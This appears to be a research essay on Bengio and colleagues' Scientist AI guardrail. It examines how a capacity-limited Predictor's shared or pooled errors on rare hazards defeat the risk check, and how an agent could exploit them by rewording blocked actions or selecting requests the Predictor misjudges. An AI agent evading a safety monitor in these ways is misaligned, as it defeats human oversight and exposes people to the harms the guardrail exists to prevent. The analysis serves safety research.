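Bengio and colleagues anticipate this problem in a remark on the assumption, conceding that the sparsity exponent, which makes dangerous Predictors so rare, can collapse if harmful errors line up with flat directions of the loss. Flat directions are changes to the Predictor that hardly affect its loss, so a band contains many Predictors that differ in those directions. The assumption requires harmful errors to be visible in the loss and to avoid the flattest directions.

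Capacity-limited models are a hard case for this condition because errors about rare events add little to the loss. If a hazard comes up once in a million questions, changing the model's estimate of its risk barely changes the loss unless the developers give it extra weight. Shared parameters make the problem worse because one change to them can lower the risk estimates for a whole class of hazards. The paper gives general reasons to expect sparsity but does not establish it for any particular harm.

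It does propose a way to look for counterexamples. Researchers could train many Predictors from different random starts, sort them by loss, and search each narrow band of loss for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove the claim, because the search might have missed some.

### When the guardrail reports no added risk

The guardrail uses the difference between the log-odds of harm with and without releasing an answer, so an error that shifts both equally doesn't affect it. Suppose withholding an answer leaves a one-in-a-million risk of harm and releasing it raises the risk to one in 10,000, a difference in log-odds of 4.6. If the Predictor's estimates of both odds are a thousand times too low, the difference is still 4.6 and the guardrail makes the same decision. A rule that blocked any answer with an estimated risk above one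 in 100,000 would wrongly release this one, because its estimated risk would be one in 10 million.

But the difference also depends on distinctions the Predictor may not make. In the earlier accident example, one request in 1,000 carried a risk of 0.5 and the rest a risk of 0.0001. Suppose these are the risks of releasing an answer, and withholding it always leaves a risk of 0.0001.

| What the Predictor can distinguish | Added log-odds, dangerous request | Added log-odds, safe request |
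|---|---|---|
| Dangerous from safe requests, and releasing from withholding | 9.2 | 0 |
| Only releasing from withholding | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Only dangerous from safe requests | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, a threshold of 3 lets every request through and a threshold of 1 blocks them all. In the third row, the Predictor may detect that a request is dangerous, but it gives the same risk whether or not the scaffold answers, so the two estimates cancel and no threshold above zero blocks anything.

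Most single answers make no difference to a large-scale harm, so a capacity-limited Predictor could easily treat them all as making none. The loss barely penalizes this error. If the Predictor can't pick out the dangerous requests, and half the questions are about releasing an answer and half about withholding it, learning to tell the two apart lowers the loss by only about 0.0001 nats per question.

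The problem is clearest in untrained networks. Bengio and colleagues suggest starting training with all probabilities near 50%, since a dangerous error would require the Predictor to give harm a low probability. This would be cautious if the guardrail used the probability itself, because the guardrail would block everything. But under the difference rule, if the probability of harm is 50% both with and without release, the added risk is zero and the guardrail lets everything through.

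This does little harm while the Predictor only answers questions, because its answers are uninformative too. But if it were used as a guardrail on another AI, it would approve every action. If some of those actions would cause H, nearly all Predictors in the untrained networks' band are dangerous, and R_shell, the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band, is close to 1. The appendix has a version of the bound that treats each band separately, so this band need not affect the result for trained networks. A scaffold could also avoid the problem by setting a second limit on the total risk.

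### Weights, margins and abstention

The paper gives several replies to the worry that a Predictor will be only approximately right. Probably the most useful is that questions about harm must make up at least some minimum share of training. If the requests in the accident example made up one in ten of a general model's predictions instead of one in 10,000, separating the dangerous ones would reduce the loss by a thousand times as much, and a limited model would be far more likely to learn the distinction. But the minimum applies to safety questions as a whole, so a rare kind of hazard could still receive very little weight.

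The developer can also leave a margin by setting α low enough to allow for errors in the Predictor's estimates. If estimates are never off by more than δ, the posterior probability can't exceed a limit when the estimate is at least δ below it. This works well for small errors of known size, but the error in the second row of the table above is 7.4 in log-odds, and a margin that large would block nearly everything. The paper's bound on δ also holds only for most questions, and the dangerous requests could all be among the exceptions.

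The scaffold can also abstain when the Predictor is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues expect an honest Predictor's forecasts to reflect its uncertainty, so the estimated risk should rise if the evidence leaves open a dangerous reading of a request. They prove that overconfident answers become vanishingly rare if the Predictor converges to the posterior as training continues. In the accident example, a pooled forecast of 0.06% would be overconfident on only one request in 1,000, but those would be exactly the dangerous ones, and the forecast itself would not mark them as uncertain. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a Predictor with finite training may be overconfident on rare questions.

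The safety case also relies on consistency. The Predictor can answer directly or by averaging over possible explanations, and training penalizes disagreement between the probabilities involved. Bengio and colleagues argue that staying consistent across paraphrases, implications and contradictions would be hard for a Predictor steering toward harm. *Latent Coherence*, a 2026 study, tests whether current frontier models already satisfy the law of total probability, under which the two routes should agree, without such training. But a pooled forecast passes this test easily. If the Predictor gives an accident a probability of 0.06% under every explanation, the average is also 0.06%.

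### Does a shared honest mistake count as coordinated?

The paper's argument does not cover "honest but uncoordinated mistakes". LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, calls these "one-off honest mistakes". Neither phrase clearly includes an honest mistake that occurs 10,000 times for the same reason.

By the paper's definitions, such a mistake does count if it causes enough harm. A Predictor is dangerous if what it releases raises the risk of H too far, and the definition doesn't mention intentions or goals. Bengio and colleagues say their argument applies whether the harmful pattern comes from a hidden goal or from ordinary approximation error. They also count a Predictor as dangerous if it systematically misinterprets certain statements and the misinterpretation leads to H.

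The theorem includes shared honest mistakes, but the reasons for expecting a small bound mostly don't apply to them. One missing distinction is enough to cause such mistakes, and training may push a limited model to drop that distinction. A reader could also take "uncoordinated" to mean that nobody intended the errors to fit together. Shared mistakes would then be outside the paper's scope, and its safety case would need a separate argument about them.

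Published responses mostly address other parts of the proposal. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum critique, objects that an AI can't learn what causes what without acting on the world, that a system limited to prediction will fall behind its rivals, and that a plan it outputs might include building an agent. These objections concern how useful the system would be and how people would use it, not the sparsity assumption.

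*AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one layer of protection and would add other, partially independent controls. How much these help depends on how independent their errors are from the Predictor's. Suppose the Predictor and a second control each miss 1% of hazards. If their errors are independent, one hazard in 10,000 gets past both. If both lack the same distinction, perhaps because they learned from the same data, they miss the same hazards and 1% get past both.

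### Choosing the action rated safest

Independent errors cause a different problem when someone uses the ratings to choose an action. Suppose an AI agent proposes 1,000 equally risky actions, and the Predictor's estimates of their log-odds of harm have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average out to zero, but the action rated safest is the one whose odds of harm the Predictor understates most, typically about 25-fold. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

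| Number of actions | Typical understatement, standard deviation 1 | Typical understatement, standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5-fold | 22-fold |
| 100 | 12-fold | 150-fold |
| 1,000 | 25-fold | 650-fold |
| 1 million | 130-fold | 17,000-fold |

The effect is smaller if the actions actually differ in safety. If the true log-odds also have a standard deviation of 1, the action rated safest among 1,000 typically has odds of harm about ten times lower than average, and the Predictor's estimate is about ten times lower still. Choosing the action rated safest therefore still reduces the risk, but by much less than the Predictor estimates.

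An exact posterior would not suffer from the optimizer's curse. Its estimates already allow for the uncertainty in the evidence, so the lowest one is still right on average if whoever picks it uses no other information. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian estimates as a remedy for this reason. The curse affects the difference between the trained Predictor and the posterior, which is largest where the model lacks capacity.

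The paper allows some selection of this kind. When several answers would each be consistent with their own effects on the world, the scaffold may release the one with the lowest predicted harm. Choosing between two equally risky candidates this way understates the risk by a factor of only about 1.8. A capable agent searching through thousands of plans would be a bigger concern. According to the podcast summary *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, Bengio now believes the Predictor can be turned into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees.

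An agent can also search by rewording a single action until it passes. Suppose the true added log-odds of an action is 3, the threshold is 1 and the errors again have a standard deviation of 1. The action has a 2.3% chance of passing on the first try. If each rewording has an independent error, the chance that at least one of 100 versions passes is 90%. If all the versions share the same error, the chance stays at 2.3%. Shared errors therefore make repeated failures more likely than independent errors do, but they limit what an agent gains by rewording.

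*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) studies a setting where this could happen. It compares agents without risk predictions, agents that may consult them, and agents that must pass a predictive check before acting. Agents in the last group can revise a blocked action and submit it again, which gives the guardrail another chance to let a harmful action through by mistake.

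Shared errors become more dangerous if the agent can recognize cases that the Predictor cannot. In the accident example, an agent that could identify the dangerous requests, and had a reason to prefer them, would submit only those, and the true risk would be 50% instead of the forecast 0.06%. The Predictor's errors would then be aimed, because the agent would be selecting them for their consequences, even though the Predictor's training didn't reward them. Bengio accepts that developers will have to design agents that don't exploit the guardrail in this way. The theorem doesn't help with that, because it limits only what training selects, and the agent makes its selection afterward.

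## Can the errors be found and moved away from dangerous cases?

A developer who knew which dangerous cases a model confuses with safe ones could train it on more of them, or stop relying on it in those cases. Finding them is harder, because checking a forecast about a one-in-a-million event takes millions of cases, and the average over them can look right even if the model is badly wrong in the few that matter. Giving dangerous situations more weight in training can make a limited model use more of its capacity on them, but someone must first decide which situations are dangerous.

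### How many cases it takes

Suppose a model puts the chance of an accident at one in 10 million when it is really one in a million. In three million independent cases, there is a 95% chance of at least one accident. But a single accident is weak evidence against the model's estimate, because there would be a 26% chance of at least one even if the estimate were right. To catch the error 95% of the time with a false-alarm rate below 5%, a tester needs about 6.3 million independent cases and would reject the estimate after three or more accidents.

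A tenfold overestimate is easier to catch. If the model predicts one accident in 100,000 cases, 630,000 cases are enough to reveal the error, because the tester only has to notice that the six or so predicted accidents are missing. Large underestimates of rare events are therefore harder to detect than overestimates, and cross-entropy also penalizes them less.

This test checks only an average. In the earlier accident example, the pooled forecast of 0.06% predicts the right total, so testing more cases would not expose the error. A tester who could pick out the dangerous requests would need only five of them to expose it. At a true risk of 50%, five requests have a 97% chance of producing at least one accident, compared with 0.3% if the forecast were right.

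Knowing where to look for errors therefore helps more than checking millions of extra cases. But that knowledge may have to come from outside the model, because sorting cases by the network's internal features can't separate requests that the network represents identically.

### Checking the tail separately

For quantities such as flood heights, a good average score doesn't guarantee a good tail, as the mixing argument showed. Allen and colleagues therefore check two properties of forecasts above a high threshold t:

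- **Occurrence.** The share of outcomes above t, divided by the average forecast probability of exceeding t, should be close to 1.
- **Severity.** When an outcome does exceed t, the forecast should give the right distribution for the size of the excess. The tester finds the percentile of each actual excess within its forecast distribution, and these percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 100.

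A forecast is tail calibrated if both properties hold in the limit as t approaches the largest possible outcome. Ordinary calibration does not guarantee this.

Neither check is enough alone. A forecaster who halves the probability of every flood above 5 metres, keeping their relative probabilities the same, passes the severity check, but twice as many such floods occur as predicted. A forecaster can also predict the right number of extreme events but get their severity wrong. In a simplified version of an example from Allen and colleagues, losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 in half of all years and 10 in the other half, and a forecaster guesses at random which kind of year it is. Losses exceed 50 in 0.34% of years, which matches the average forecast probability. But nearly all those losses come in years with a mean of 10, so they exceed 50 by about 10 on average, while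 half the forecasts put the expected excess at only 1.

The threshold t must be low enough that some recorded outcomes exceed it. A million records contain about 1,000 cases above the 99.9th percentile but only about one beyond the one-in-a-million level, so any conclusion about the far tail still depends on extrapolation.

Calibration checks don't rank forecasters. An obvious way to rank them on extremes is to multiply each score by a weight that is larger for extreme outcomes, but Ólafsdóttir and colleagues point out that the result is not a proper score unless the weight is constant. Forecasters can gain by exaggerating, because a missed disaster counts for more than a false alarm. The threshold-weighted CRPS avoids this by putting the weight on thresholds:

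∫ w(x)(F(x) − 1(x ≥ y))² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most x, y is the actual outcome, and 1(x ≥ y) is 1 if x ≥ y and 0 otherwise. If w is 1 above 5 metres and 0 below, the score adds up the Brier scores for every flood level above 5 metres. Dry years count too, so a forecaster who exaggerates the chance of a flood gets a worse score whenever no flood comes.

Ólafsdóttir and colleagues recommend that the user of the forecasts, not the forecaster, choose w. They also propose a rescaled version of the score, because the ordinary one gives more importance to places where extremes vary more, even though towns with smaller floods may have built only for smaller floods.

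### Sampling rare outputs

Testers can study a language model's outputs without waiting for events in the world. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When each model answered once, always choosing the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to between 0.3% and 17% of the requests, depending on the model. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, between 18% and 99.5% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

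Sampling on that scale is expensive, so they used importance sampling. They drew answers from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then corrected for the alteration:

estimated risk = average of h(x) × P_original(x)/P_altered(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if an automated judge rates answer x as harmful and 0 otherwise. If the altered copy is 100 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, each appearance of that answer counts as one hundredth. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000.

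Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the unaltered model and periodically shift their sampling budget toward unfinished answers that look more likely to end in the rare event. They report that this gives more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling.

Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's weights, and the judge can be wrong. They also found that ordinary rewordings of a request could change the risk by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the risk for another.

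These methods measure what a model produces, not whether its forecasts are right. They could help a tester add up the probability that a predictor gives to a broad event, such as any continuation in which a reactor catches fire. The tester would still need evidence about reactors to judge whether that total is too low.

### Failures missing from the evaluation set

Some inputs will appear only after release. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model misbehave, an evaluation with a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment with ten billion will contain about a hundred. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) uses this example to introduce its study of a forecasting method that Jones and colleagues proposed in 2025. The method scores how close the model came to failing on each evaluation input, plots the highest scores against the logarithm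 of their rarity, and extends a straight line through them to the size of the deployment.

Schwarzer and Niekum gave models real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The line underestimated the worst case for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In an example chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for another 2,050 prompts.

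Sampling noise is unlikely to explain a forecast that is too low, since noise has been shown to usually make this method predict too high. The forecast is too low if the tail is heavier than a straight line implies, or if the deployment contains a rare kind of input that the evaluation set lacks. If scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on the rare kind, no forecaster who sees only common inputs can predict the rare kind's scores.

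Angell and colleagues predicted the worst case on unseen requests more successfully, but their test was easier because they split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random. Almost every request in the unseen set therefore also appeared in the evaluation set in a different wording.

Schwarzer and Niekum change the model to make its failures easier to predict. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, and trained the model to reduce the forecast's error, blocking updates that reduced it by raising a risk score. In a test where a language model had to keep a password secret, the squared error fell about 60-fold, and the worst-case risk also fell. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version reduced the squared error about threefold.

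They trained models of up to eight billion parameters. They warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of risk. For example, a model might learn to leak the password later in its reply, where the score doesn't measure it. They sampled longer replies to check for this and found no leaks. But the training sets had to contain the rare kinds of input, so the method doesn't protect against a kind that nobody has collected.

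### Weighting situations or weighting outcomes

Once developers know about a type of dangerous context, they can give it more weight in training. If the weight depends only on the context, this has the same effect as making that context more common. Errors in it add more to the loss, but the true conditional probability is still the best forecast.

A weight that depends on the outcome changes the best forecast. Suppose an event has a true risk d, and training multiplies the loss by c whenever the event happens. The expected loss is

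−[cd ln q + (1 − d) ln(1 − q)],

which is lowest at q = cd/(cd + 1 − d). With a risk of 0.001 and a weight of 100, the best forecast is about 0.09. Dividing the forecast odds by 100 recovers the true risk, but only if whoever uses the forecast knows about the weight.

Weighting an outcome and weighting a context are easy to confuse when the data are text. A developer who adds extra accident reports to a collection of flight records is weighting an outcome, and the model will overestimate how often flights crash. To weight the context, the developer must also add records of flights that took off in the same conditions and landed safely. The extra reports do less harm to forecasts of what follows a crash, because by then the crash is part of the context.

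In the accident example, recognizing dangerous requests reduces the average loss by 0.0033 nats per request when they make up 0.1% of the training data. Raising their share to 10% makes that reduction 39 times as large, about 0.13 nats. If the model then learns to recognize them, its forecasts will also be right in deployment, where dangerous requests are still rare.

If the model doesn't learn to tell dangerous requests from safe ones, its shared forecast rises from 0.06% to 5%. For the dangerous requests, the forecast is then 10 times too low, down from 830 times, but for the safe ones it is 500 times too high. The model predicts 50,000 accidents per million requests when about 600 happen, and an operator who blocks every request with a forecast above 1% will block them all.

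Even if recognizing the dangerous accident requests reduces the loss by 0.13 nats per accident request, a general model may not learn to do it. If accident requests are one in 10,000 of its predictions, the average reduction is only 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ nats per prediction. Using the same 10,000 bits to store 1,300 birthplaces would reduce the loss about 50 times as much. The developer would therefore have to raise accident requests to about 0.5% of all predictions before recognizing the dangerous ones became the better use of capacity.

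### Making rare facts worth storing

Gu and colleagues had the same problem with their invented biographies. When the biographies made up 30% of the training text, the 410-million-parameter model still recalled almost none of them, and its average accuracy on general tasks had already fallen by about two percentage points.

Discarding some of the biographies worked better because the rest then appeared often enough to be worth storing.

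| Biographies kept | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 100% | near zero |
| 62.5% | near zero |
| 56.25% | 39.8% |
| 50% | 37.5% |
| 25% | 23.5% |

Keeping as many as possible without crossing the threshold gave the best result, but keeping slightly too many lost nearly everything. A developer who doesn't know the threshold is safer staying some way below it.

Gu and colleagues also took partly trained models and trained them further on real Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 people. Dropping half the biographies quadrupled the number of facts learned. Adding compact versions, with just a name, birth date and occupation, worked better still. The researchers held biographies at 10% of all the training text and added compact versions amounting to 10% or 30% of the original biographies' length. The model learned 4 times as many facts with the smaller addition and 20 times as many with the larger one.

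These experiments measured recall of facts, so they don't show whether forecasts of risk would stay calibrated. If the training examples described hazards, discarding some would mean choosing which hazards the model never learns. Rewriting the examples more compactly avoids that choice, but a short list of things that went wrong would give bad outcomes too much weight unless it also included similar situations that ended safely.

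### Training for the worst group

Developers can also let an algorithm set the weights. In group distributionally robust optimization, they divide the data into groups, and the algorithm raises the weights of high-loss groups during training to minimize the worst group's loss instead of the overall average. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies this method to reasoning tasks. According to *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026), researchers have used it to choose pretraining data, align models with people's preferences and train one model to copy another.

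A perfect forecast can still have a high loss. In the accident example, the dangerous requests have a loss of 0.69 nats even under perfect forecasts, because their outcomes are 50/50. If the model must give every request the same forecast, minimizing the worst group's loss results in a forecast of 50%, which is 5,000 times too high for the safe requests. Minimizing the worst group's excess loss instead results in a forecast of about 20%.

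Excess loss is therefore the better target, but calculating it requires knowing the lowest achievable loss. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) describes how DoReMi, a method for choosing pretraining data, uses a reference model's loss instead. If the reference model also fails to recognize the dangerous requests, its loss on them will be just as high, and the method will show no excess loss to correct.

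DoReMi also chooses its weights by training a small model. Gu and colleagues warn that a small model may reveal little about what a larger one would learn from a small part of the data. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), however, cites evidence that data mixtures rank similarly whether they are tested on small or large models. Both could be true, since the ranking may depend mostly on common material, while a rare hazard can appear too seldom for the small model to learn but often enough for the large one.

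Outliers are another difficulty. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling* notes that they tend to dominate the worst case, so one variant discards a fraction of the highest-loss examples. This makes sense if those examples are mislabelled. But an accident to which the model gave almost no probability also has a very high loss, and loss alone isn't enough to tell it from a mistake in the records.

### Do weights still matter in large networks?

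Several experiments suggest that the effect of loss weights fades in large networks. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small image network on 100 examples each of two handwritten digits and 10 each of two others. With ordinary cross-entropy, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but could not tell the rare ones apart until step 183. With loss weights that balanced the classes, it improved on all four digits together and had learned them by about step 70.

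They explain this with a simplified model in which the common digits' distinctions are √R times as strong in the data as the rare digits', where R is the ratio of common to rare examples. The network learns stronger distinctions proportionally sooner, so with R = 10 the rare ones take about three times as long. Suitable weights remove this delay, but with enough training the weighted and unweighted networks reach the same result. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports that the effect of weighting fades similarly on photographs, and *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites earlier findings that weights affect larger models less than smaller ones.

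The reason is that these networks can fit every training example almost perfectly. Once the loss on an example is close to zero, multiplying it by 100 hardly matters. A capacity-limited model never reaches that point. Neither does a model forecasting events that remain uncertain given the context, unless it memorizes each outcome. Large language models usually process each pretraining example only once, as *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* notes, so they have little chance to memorize most of them.

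Weights should therefore still matter in pretraining, where *Data Optimization for LLMs* calls domain weighting critically important. They may matter much less when a developer trains a large model on many passes over a small set of safety examples. This is an inference from work on classification and general ability, and direct evidence on forecasts of rare hazards would be more convincing.

### Hazards that nobody listed

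Developers can give a hazard more weight only if they or an algorithm can identify it. Worst-group training requires the groups to be defined in advance, and a hazard hidden inside a large, otherwise safe group barely raises that group's loss. Weighting 20 examples of a fault a hundredfold also doesn't add the information that 2,000 different examples would, and a large model may memorize the 20.

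Reweighting can make a model worse at recognizing hazards that aren't on the list. To make room for a newly weighted distinction, a model with limited capacity has to give up others, and the first to go are those that save the least loss per bit. Some of these will be trivia, such as the birthplaces of minor politicians, but others may be rare, unlisted hazards that the model barely recognized before. A test on the listed hazards would show the improvement but not the new errors. The guardrail's margins and abstention don't solve this, because a model that no longer recognizes a hazard can't be expected to report uncertainty about it.

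A larger model eases the trade-off. Keeping a random sample of unweighted data for testing would also help, although a sample small enough to check by hand would contain few unlisted hazards.

### Choosing weights is a judgment of value

A pure predictor is appealing partly because nobody has to specify human values to train it. It is trained to predict whatever the evidence supports, and people can decide separately what to do with the forecasts. But if a limited predictor needs extra weight on dangerous situations, someone has to decide what counts as dangerous and how much each danger matters. These decisions can't be based on how often the situations occur, because their rarity is why the model would otherwise drop the distinctions that matter in them.

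The Scientist AI proposal already contains such a decision, the designers' choice of the harmful event H. Bengio and colleagues say people should make this normative decision. They add that specifying harm well enough to withstand optimization pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. In their view, H need not be perfect because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. But they also require a minimum training weight on questions about H, so the choice of H would also affect which distinctions a capacity-limited Predictor learns.

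Rough weights change the model's errors but not its target, because the exact posterior is still the only Predictor with zero loss as long as every question has positive weight. If a developer overrates chemical hazards threefold, the model learns more chemistry than it should but does not exaggerate chemical risks. The mistake changes what the model learns only for distinctions within a factor of three of the cut-off. A threefold mistake in an agent's goal could be far more serious, because the agent would search for actions that exploit it.

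Bengio and colleagues also restrict how the weights can vary. If a coin toss will decide whether a chemical leak drifts toward a town or out to sea, their symmetry condition requires equal weight on the question about the town and the question about the sea. Developers can therefore give more weight to questions about the leak, but not to the answer they prefer.

The reply is convincing about the target, but people will rely on the trained model, which will have errors. One developer might give extra weight to industrial accidents and another to bank failures. Both predictors could be honest, yet each would miss hazards that the other recognizes. Leaving the weights alone would not be neutral either, because the hazards the model learns would then depend on what people happened to write about. Choosing weights still requires much less than a full specification of human values. It takes a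 list of serious harms and a rough idea of their importance, and people who disagree about much else might agree on most of it.

The timing of this judgment also matters. After an accident, developers would naturally find out what the model missed, give it more weight and retrain. Adding the accident to the data is acceptable, because Bengio and colleagues allow later events into a new dataset as ordinary records. But choosing new weights according to how the old model's answers turned out comes close to breaking their ban on training signals from consequences. A developer who did this after every accident would be selecting models partly by their effects on the world.
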